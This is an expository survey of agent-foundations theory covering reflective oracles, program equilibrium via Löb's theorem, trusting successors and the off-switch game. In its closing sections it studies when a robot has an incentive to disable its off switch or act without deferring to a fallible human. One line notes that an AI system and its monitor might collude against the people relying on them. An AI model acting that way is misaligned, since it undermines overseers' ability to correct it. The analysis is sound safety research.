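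Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or to defect from round 5 on. If she defects in round 5, she gains 0.3 against the defector. Against tit-for-tat, she can return to cooperating in round 6, which gives her 1 and then 0 instead of 0.6 twice, a loss of only 0.2. If she is patient, her best plan is therefore to defect once and return to cooperating if Bob cooperated in that round. No strategy in the class does that, because tit-for-tat never defects first and the others never stop defecting once they start, so Bob's prior gives Alice's actual strategy a probability of zero.

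Bob could add Alice's strategy to his hypotheses. But then his own best response might change to a strategy outside Alice's hypothesis class, and if she added that strategy, her best response might change again. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) identify this loop as the core of the problem. Solving the problem requires a hypothesis class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its members.

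### An oracle for programs that consult it

More computing power doesn't provide such a class. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows why with the game Matching Pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if the choices match, while Bob wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and know each other's code. If both could predict the other, Alice would always match and Bob would always mismatch, which is impossible. If each tries to run the other's program, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that use the device themselves.

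Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is a device that may answer some questions at random. A reflective oracle takes a program *M* and a number *p*, and answers whether *M* returns 1 with a probability above *p*. *M* may consult the same oracle. For programs that always halt, the rules are:

- If the probability is above *p*, the answer is yes.
- If it is below *p*, the answer is no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

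Suppose *M* queries the oracle about whether *M* will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, *M* would always return 0, and if it always answered no, *M* would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, *M* returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a coin flip in that case. A logical inductor handles sentences about its own prices similarly, by settling on 50 cents. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all such programs at once.

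An agent with two actions needs only one question to choose between them. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the expected utilities of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *E* be a program that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if no. With utilities of 0.8 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 0, the probability is 0.6, so the agent takes action 1. *E* can work out the utilities by simulating a world that contains other agents, who also consult the oracle.

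In Matching Pennies, a reflective oracle makes both players choose heads with probability 1/2. If Alice chose heads more often, the oracle would have Bob always play tails. Alice would then always play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she favours heads. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents using such an oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of their game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle decides which one the agents play. The construction also assumes that the laws of physics run on the same oracle as the agents.

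### Agents that learn about each other

Those agents have a model of each other's programs. Leike and colleagues instead gave agents AIXI's task of learning about an unknown world. Each agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate. The Bayesian average of these hypotheses is itself one of them, and a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for that average. So each agent, unlike AIXI, has hypotheses in which the world contains other agents as powerful as itself.

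They also showed that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit, like the limiting prices of a logical inductor. A program answers the first *k* questions to a precision of 2⁻*ᵏ*, checks the answers by running the programs they ask about for *k* steps, and then moves on to *k* + 1 questions. If no extension passes the check, it backtracks. It returns to each level only finitely often, so every answer eventually stops changing.

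A grain of truth is not enough for players who don't know what game they are in. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever in Matching Pennies, and Bob always plays heads. Alice wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob one third, although either could win every round by adapting to the other. Each acts optimally under a prior that gives high probability to a world where any break in the routine ends all future reward. Neither breaks the routine, so neither learns that this is false.

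Leike and colleagues therefore switched the agents to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make the agent explore. If all agents do this in any computable game, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1, for every ε above zero. The agents don't need to know the rules or even that other players exist. However, the theorem compares each policy only with what the agent can still achieve, so an agent whose exploration has caused a permanent loss may still count as successful.

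Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer began with, ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supplied a proof in which each player's prior covers every strategy a program with the oracle can compute, and play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium without Thompson sampling. In Matching Pennies between players who care almost entirely about the current round, both end up playing heads about half the time.

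Two earlier impossibility results seem to rule this out. In 1997 and 2005 John Nachbar showed that, in many games, a class of strategies can't have all of these properties:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives at least some fixed probability.

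The oracle's class lacks the last property. It contains a random strategy that uses the oracle in round *t* to do the opposite of what the *t*-th program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore at some point takes an action to which the random strategy gives zero probability.

The other result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 2001, adds a small random amount to each payoff. A Bayesian player has a reason to randomize only if two actions are exactly equally good, which almost never happens once the payoffs are changed this way. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equally good. It is hard to see what would do this for real players. They also find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same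 oracle, though they suggest that members of a common culture might share something like one.

Their strategies, like those of 2016, are computable only in the limit. This is an improvement on AIXI with an infinite horizon, which is not computable even in the limit, but computability in the limit gives no bound on how long a good approximation takes.

### Agents that predict themselves

The agents of Leike and colleagues can model each other, but each still treats its own policy as outside the environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes, programs that produce both its actions and its percepts, so it has to predict itself along with everything else. Predicting both actions and percepts isn't enough to remove the separation. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter studied in 2025, predicts both, but its own behaviour is still outside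 its hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, and the second uses a new oracle that answers questions such as whether the next bit of the history will be a 1 with probability above *p*. This probability is the agent's own Bayesian prediction, averaged over programs that consult the same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but their definition doesn't require it to be computable in any sense.

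A reflective oracle has to assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never halt, which distorts the average. The new oracle leaves those programs out, but it requires all agents to share one prior. With the new oracle, a program must also set a limit on its queries for each bit of output before making any of them, so agents can plan only finitely many steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow different priors and planning over infinitely many steps.

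The conclusion also changes, because an agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the agent cooperates because doing so is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. In the only Nash equilibrium, both defect. This result depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it. An agent that considered only what its action *causes* would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. One version of the theorem requires the agents to plan further and further ahead over time.

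AIXI cannot consider itself part of the environment or consider other AIXI agents, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this framework with addressing both gaps. That describes the hypotheses fairly, but the agents still depend on an oracle that nobody can build.

### When the prior is bad

The prior that kept Alice and Bob in their routines comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper examines an easily missed assumption in AIXI, the choice of programming language. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, so AIXI's prior does too. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter proved that it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts.

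Take any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary AIXI prior's average over all environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs from π. Now build a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. As long as the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no evidence ever changes their relative weights. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most

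ε/(1 + ε).

The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it never expects more than about 0.0099 from departing. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows π and earns 1/3 on average, although it could earn 1/2 by flipping a coin.

This undermines a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same language, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different ones. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets almost the maximum score in some language.

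Hutter had also proved, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that in the class of all computable environments this is true of every policy π. If a rival did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere, the two policies would have to choose different actions after some shared history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Hutter's theorem is still true, but it doesn't favour AIXI over any other agent, just as Shah's utility functions over whole histories don't favour any behaviour over another.

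AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally in some smaller classes of environments, if they can always recover from their mistakes and they look further and further ahead. In the full class of environments, an agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more, and one such agent approaches optimal average performance whatever language defines its prior. But it has to try actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous.

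### Hypotheses that leave things open

Reflective oracles enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes a true one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, instead makes the hypotheses less specific. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and is true if the set contains the real environment. An agent can therefore have a true hypothesis about an environment that is far too complex for it to simulate.

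Given a credal set *C*, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

min over μ in *C* of E_μ^π[*U*],

its expected utility in the worst case that *C* allows.

Suppose Alice plays Matching Pennies against Bob, who is much smarter than she is, with a payoff of 1 for a win. If her only hypothesis is that Bob might do anything, always playing heads has a worst case of 0, and playing heads 70 percent of the time has a worst case of 0.3. Flipping a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2 if Bob can't see the coin, so under the rule she flips it. If she knows instead that Bob plays heads with probability at least 0.6 in every round, playing heads guarantees an expected payoff of 0.6, so she plays heads. She doesn't need a model of how Bob thinks in either case.

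The agent must also learn which of its hypotheses are true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a guarantee for the simplest setting, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Each option has a credal set, and in every round an adversary can pick any distribution from it. The agent's regret after *N* rounds is the amount by which its expected total reward falls short of *N* times the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis. For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, an algorithm keeps the regret to the order of

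√*N*,

apart from logarithmic factors. After 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round is about a tenth of what it was. If it is true that Bob plays heads at least 60 percent of the time, Alice's average payoff will therefore approach at least 0.6, even if no program could compute Bob's strategy.

This replaces realizability with the much weaker requirement that at least one hypothesis be true. The strength of the guarantee depends on how specific that hypothesis is. If Bob always plays heads but Alice's only true hypothesis is that he might do anything, she is guaranteed just 1/2 per round, while an ordinary Bayesian who considered "always heads" would soon win every round. The bound also holds only on average, and the algorithm has to know *N* in advance. Whether it can be run efficiently is an open question. Because a choice in one round doesn't affect the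 options in the next, the setting leaves out the irreversible mistakes that make exploration dangerous for AIXI.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes settings where actions change what happens next. In one kind of hypothesis there, each state has a single recommended action, with a guaranteed minimum for the reward plus the value of the next state. The results of all other actions are left open. Such hypotheses resemble those of Oesterheld and colleagues. An early comparison with standard agents, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), reports an advantage in the worst case, which the decision rule is designed to improve.

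## Cooperation and trust between programs without unlimited proof search

Programs that can read each other's source code can try to prove what the other will do before they choose, whereas the players in the previous section had to learn about each other or rely on an oracle. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before picking an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

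In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 0.6 each for mutual cooperation and 0.3 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the victim gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots get 0.6 each, and a player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 0.3, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

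### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

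Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it has a proof that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress that ends in mutual defection.

Let □*P* be the arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when Peano Arithmetic has a proof of *P*. Löb's theorem is:

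If Peano Arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

Peano Arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P*. For example, unless it is inconsistent, it can't prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3 is true."

Now let *A* be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* the claim that the second does. The argument has three steps:

1. If *A* has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □*A* → *B*. In the same way, □*B* → *A*.
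2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. Peano Arithmetic can establish all of this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "*A* and *B*", and both programs find the proofs they need.

Vladimir Slepnev had proved this earlier in an unpublished draft. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, since the argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof. The result also depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot, because the same argument works with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

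FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 0.6 when it could have had 1 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by requiring a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, that means proving that FairBot's search for a proof will fail. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore conducts its second search in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It then cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

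The theorems of Barasz and colleagues assume that programs can search for proofs without limit. A real FairBot that did this against a defector would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist and never choose an action. Barasz and colleagues expected all of their theorems to hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters, but they didn't work out the details.

### A limit on the length of proofs

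Suppose FairBot*ₖ* considers only proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if it finds none. Write □*ₖP* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters". Löb's theorem fails if we simply replace provability with □*ₖ*, because Peano Arithmetic can prove □*ₖP* → *P* without proving *P*. For example, let *P* be 1 + 1 = 3 and let *k* be 1,000. Peano Arithmetic can verify, by checking every string of up to 1,000 characters, that none of them proves *P*. It therefore proves that □*ₖP* is false, from which □*ₖP* → *P* follows trivially, but it doesn't prove *P*.

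A second difficulty is that two FairBots can use a proof of their cooperation only if it fits within *k* characters. Raising *k* might not help, because *k* is part of the program, so raising it changes the statement that needs proving.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, published in a journal in 2019, solved both problems by treating all values of *k* together. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be the length limit. The theorem is:

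If the proof system proves, for all *k* at once, that □_{*f*(*k*)} *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The condition "for all *k* at once" rules out the trick with 1 + 1 = 3, because checking every string of 1,000 characters proves nothing about strings of 1,001. A single proof covering every length would prove consistency.

The theorem also requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, allows abbreviations, and can write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols, as binary notation does. When a statement has a proof of at most *n* characters, the system must be able to prove that fact in at most *E*(*n*) characters, where *E*(*c* log *k*) grows more slowly than *f*(*k*) for any positive constant *c*.

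This leaves room for an intermediate length *g*(*k*), which grows faster than log *k* but slowly enough that *E*(*g*(*k*)) still grows more slowly than *f*(*k*). Critch then uses a standard method for building self-referential sentences to get a statement ψ(*k*) that is provably equivalent to

□_{*g*(*k*)} ψ(*k*) → *p*(*k*).

The rest of the proof holds for all sufficiently large *k*:

1. Suppose ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the equivalent statement, □_{*g*(*k*)} ψ(*k*) → *p*(*k*).
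2. The system can also prove □_{*g*(*k*)} ψ(*k*), the first half of that statement, in at most *E*(*g*(*k*)) characters.
3. Together, these give a proof of *p*(*k*) that is shorter than *f*(*k*). By the premise of the theorem, *p*(*k*) is then true.
4. So if ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, *p*(*k*) is true. This is just what ψ(*k*) asserts, so the system has now proved ψ(*k*), with a single proof that covers every large *k*.
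5. To get a proof for one particular *k*, we only need to fill in the number, which takes on the order of log *k* extra characters. For large *k* the result fits within *g*(*k*), so ψ(*k*) does have a proof that short. By step 4, *p*(*k*) is true.

The regress disappears because one general argument has a fixed length, and adapting it to a particular limit adds very little to it. A limit of a billion characters, for example, takes only 30 binary digits to write.

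For FairBot, *p*(*k*) is the claim that FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with its copy, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The premise holds because FairBot*ₖ* cooperates whenever it finds a proof of *p*(*k*) within its limit. Two FairBots therefore cooperate once *k* is large enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none had at first given the right answer with a valid argument. He also proved a version for two different programs with different limits. It applies when each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each searches somewhat further when its opponent's code is longer.

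So the conclusion holds again for programs that always finish, but only when the limit on proof length, *k*, is above an unknown threshold. Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. The search can still be slow even with this limit, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with *k*.

### Which results survive the limit

Critch had only estimated how quickly *E* grows, and expected growth in proportion to *n* for a well-designed system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a bound for a specific version of Peano Arithmetic and verified the whole argument in the proof checker Lean. Their bound, a polynomial of degree 16, is much weaker than Critch's estimate but still sufficient, because the argument applies *E* only to proofs that are tiny compared with *k*. Proving the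 bound takes up about 96,000 of the formalization's 159,000 lines.

They also worked on the ten open problems that Critch, Dennis and Russell listed in 2022. One was what happens when FairBot*ₖ* meets CUPOD with the same limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns FairBot's code into CUPOD's, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit.

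Löb's theorem also overturned a 2022 example about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had thought that this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates. But if the program proves the sentence, it defects, which makes the sentence trivially true because its "if" part is false. By bounded Löb, the proof therefore exists for large *k*, and the program defects against every opponent.

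PrudentBot remains the important open case. If both of its searches are limited to *k* characters, it must prove within *k* characters that another search of length *k* fails. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system for this, but the limited version could only raise its limit. If PrudentBot finds the proof, it cooperates with itself and with FairBot. Otherwise, all of them defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it finds the proof, the system can prove in about *k* characters that it contains no contradiction of about that length. Logicians don't know whether it can. Barasz and colleagues' expectation has therefore been confirmed for FairBot but not yet for PrudentBot.

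### Simulation in place of proof

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version of FairBot that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it, and cooperates if the simulated opponent does.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on, with probability ε of stopping at each level. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 19 nested simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the one that simulated it cooperates too, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always get a payoff of 0.6.

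Suppose one player submits a program that always defects instead. Oesterheld's program then cooperates 5 percent of the time, so the defector gets

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335,

which is much less than 0.6. With ε = 0.5 the defector would get 0.65, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The program itself averages 0.285 against the defector, whereas FairBot would get 0.3. Replacing proof with simulation therefore costs a small amount of exploitation, and in return the method is easy to program and works on opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

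With three players, ε-grounded simulation might never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that each program would have to simulate two others, so with ε = 0.05, every simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation there will be. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some of the first numbers removed, so it has fewer levels left.

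With this shared sequence, such programs can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the sequence, they reach more equilibria than Oesterheld's original program but fewer than programs that compare source code. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without it, no simulation-based program of the general kind they consider can reach all the equilibria that programs comparing source code can.

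All of these results still assume that programs can see each other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this assumption in an experiment with eight programs, each of which received only a probability distribution over which opponent it faced. In one setting, a program cooperated if it was at least 80 percent likely to be facing an opponent that it would cooperate with under full information. When the information each program received removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about its opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume that searches with unknown outcomes fail. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly. Duclaux and colleagues don't consider more cooperation good in general, because an AI system and its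 AI monitor might cooperate against the people who rely on the monitoring.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps FairBots cooperate, but it is an obstacle for an agent that wants to build a successor. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe, and that wants to build a more capable successor with the same rule and proof system.

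The agent can show that if the successor takes an action *b*, then "*b* is safe" has a proof. To conclude that *b* is in fact safe, it needs

□(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe.

An agent may build a successor that uses the same proof system. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove "if the successor proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions the agent can already prove safe itself. So it can't give the successor general permission to act on its own proofs, and having to approve every action in advance would defeat the purpose of building the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. FairBot doesn't face it because a proof that FairBot cooperates causes FairBot to cooperate, whereas a proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe.

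An agent can avoid the obstacle by approving a successor with a weaker proof system, if the agent has an extra axiom stating that the weaker system proves only truths about safety. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so an agent with ten such axioms runs out after ten generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. The same paper observes that the difficulty begins before any successor exists, because the agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning.

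The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Replacing proofs with some other automatic test doesn't help in general either. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test that always finishes can approve exactly those successors that are improvements.

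### Probability in place of certainty

One could object that an agent never has proofs about the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any such proof depends on assumed prior probabilities for observations, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This suggests dropping the requirement of certainty, and in 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz examined how much self-knowledge an agent could then have.

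Arithmetic can't define its own truth, as Tarski showed, but Christiano and his co-authors proved that a system of probabilities can come close to describing itself. There is a coherent assignment of probabilities *P*, over a language with a symbol for *P* itself, such that for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

If *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1.

An agent with these probabilities is certain of each of its own probabilities to any finite precision. It avoids the usual paradoxes because it isn't certain of the exact values. If *G* is the sentence "*P*(*G*) is below 1/2", the only consistent value of *P*(*G*) is exactly 1/2, as with the program that asked a reflective oracle about its own output. An agent can therefore know nearly everything about the beliefs of a successor that uses the same probabilities, which removes part of the obstacle.

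The agent is certain that *P*(*G*) lies within 1/10 of 1/2, within 1/100, and within every other such margin. But it can't be more than 50 percent sure that *P*(*G*) equals 1/2, because *G* is the sentence "*P*(*G*) is below 1/2" and the agent gives it probability 1/2. These probabilities violate Gaifman's condition on statements about all numbers, as do the limiting prices of a logical inductor. The theorem shows only that such probabilities exist. The result of Mercier and colleagues implies that no program can compute them, because they are coherent and cover arithmetic.

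Deciding whether to build a successor also takes more than knowing its beliefs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, said they had no probabilistic version of their construction because new evidence can lower a high probability, whereas a proof remains valid whatever the successor learns later. It added that they had no good version for agents with bounded resources either. Logical inductors, developed since then, compute probabilities and come to trust their own later ones, but they don't choose actions, so they don't supply the missing rule for approving a successor.

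## The off-switch game when the robot or the human falls short of the ideal

A robot with an off switch has to decide whether to trust the person who can press it, much as the agents at the end of the previous section had to decide whether to trust a successor. Even a robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to disable the switch, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves that a robot has an incentive to leave its switch alone if it wants whatever the human wants and is unsure what that is.

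### Deferring as a way to learn

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how it depends on what happens. The robot has to learn this from the human's behaviour. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game, in which the robot is considering an action that has utility *U* for the human. It can:

- act at once, which gives both players *U*;
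- switch itself off, which gives both players 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The human knows *U* and switches the robot off exactly when *U* is negative. The robot has only a probability distribution for *U*. It expects E[*U*] from acting and E[max(*U*, 0)] from waiting. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, waiting gains it

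Δ = min( P(*U* > 0) · E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) · E[−*U* | *U* < 0] ).

The first term is the average benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell. A robot is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks the utility for her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the robot is more confident that she would benefit, with a range of −10 to 90, booking outright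 is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The robot still asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so, compared with 8 in the first case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent must choose from a fixed set of options *f* and can first learn, for free, which of several propositions *E* is true. Good's theorem states that

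Σ P(*E*) · max_*f* E[*f* | *E*] ≥ max_*f* E[*f*].

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns first, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses now. The inequality holds because the option that looks best now is still available after learning, and the agent may find a better one. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from Alice's decision whether *U* is positive.

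Waiting for the human benefits the robot only if her decision depends on *U*. If the switch might instead be triggered by something unrelated to *U*, such as lightning, waiting gives the robot a weighted average of E[*U*] and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two.

The theorem has many assumptions:

- The human knows *U* and never makes a mistake about the switch.
- The robot's payoff is the human's payoff, and the robot has a correct model of what that might be.
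- The robot maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' theorem.
- The robot perceives the human's decision correctly.
- Asking costs nothing.
- The robot has no relevant information that the human lacks.
- The human's preferences are complete, so one number can describe how good the action is.
- The game has one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*.

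Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the last assumption fails, the robot might disable its switch, learn about *U* in some other way, and then decide for itself.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves dropped the assumption that the human is perfect. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car can determine quite well what it should do and the toddler can't.

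In their model, the human lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)).

With β close to 0 the human is almost perfect, and with a very large β they might as well flip a coin. In between, they mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction).

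A correction is a human decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The term with |μ| is the loss these corrections would cause if they were independent of *U*. The other term is how strongly the human's decisions respond to *U*, multiplied by how unsure the robot is about *U*.

Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 30, which is close to the first hotel example. With a perfect human, Δ is about 11.3 − 3.7 = 7.6, so the robot waits. With a human who flips a coin, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 × 1/2, so Δ is −5 and the robot acts without asking. A robot that is certain of *U* waits only if the human is sure to decide correctly.

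Designers might respond by making the robot more uncertain, but this makes it less useful, since a robot with no idea what the human wants can't tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Additional uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value of what it did, and that value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

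The formula above requires a normal distribution and one particular pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed both restrictions. Because the human has only two options, any kind of irrationality can be described by the probability of choosing the worse one. The robot's best choice therefore depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if it is good, its average utility if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

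Waiting is better than acting if and only if

P(bad) · P(human stops it | bad) · (average harm) > P(good) · P(human stops it | good) · (average benefit).

The robot asks only if the harm the human is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit they are expected to block by mistake. Suppose Alice rejects 90 percent of bad hotels but also 20 percent of good ones. In the first hotel example, the expected harm prevented is 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2 and the expected benefit blocked is 0.6 × 0.2 × 30 = 3.6, so the robot still asks. If she rejected half the good hotels, the expected benefit blocked would be 9 and the robot would book without asking.

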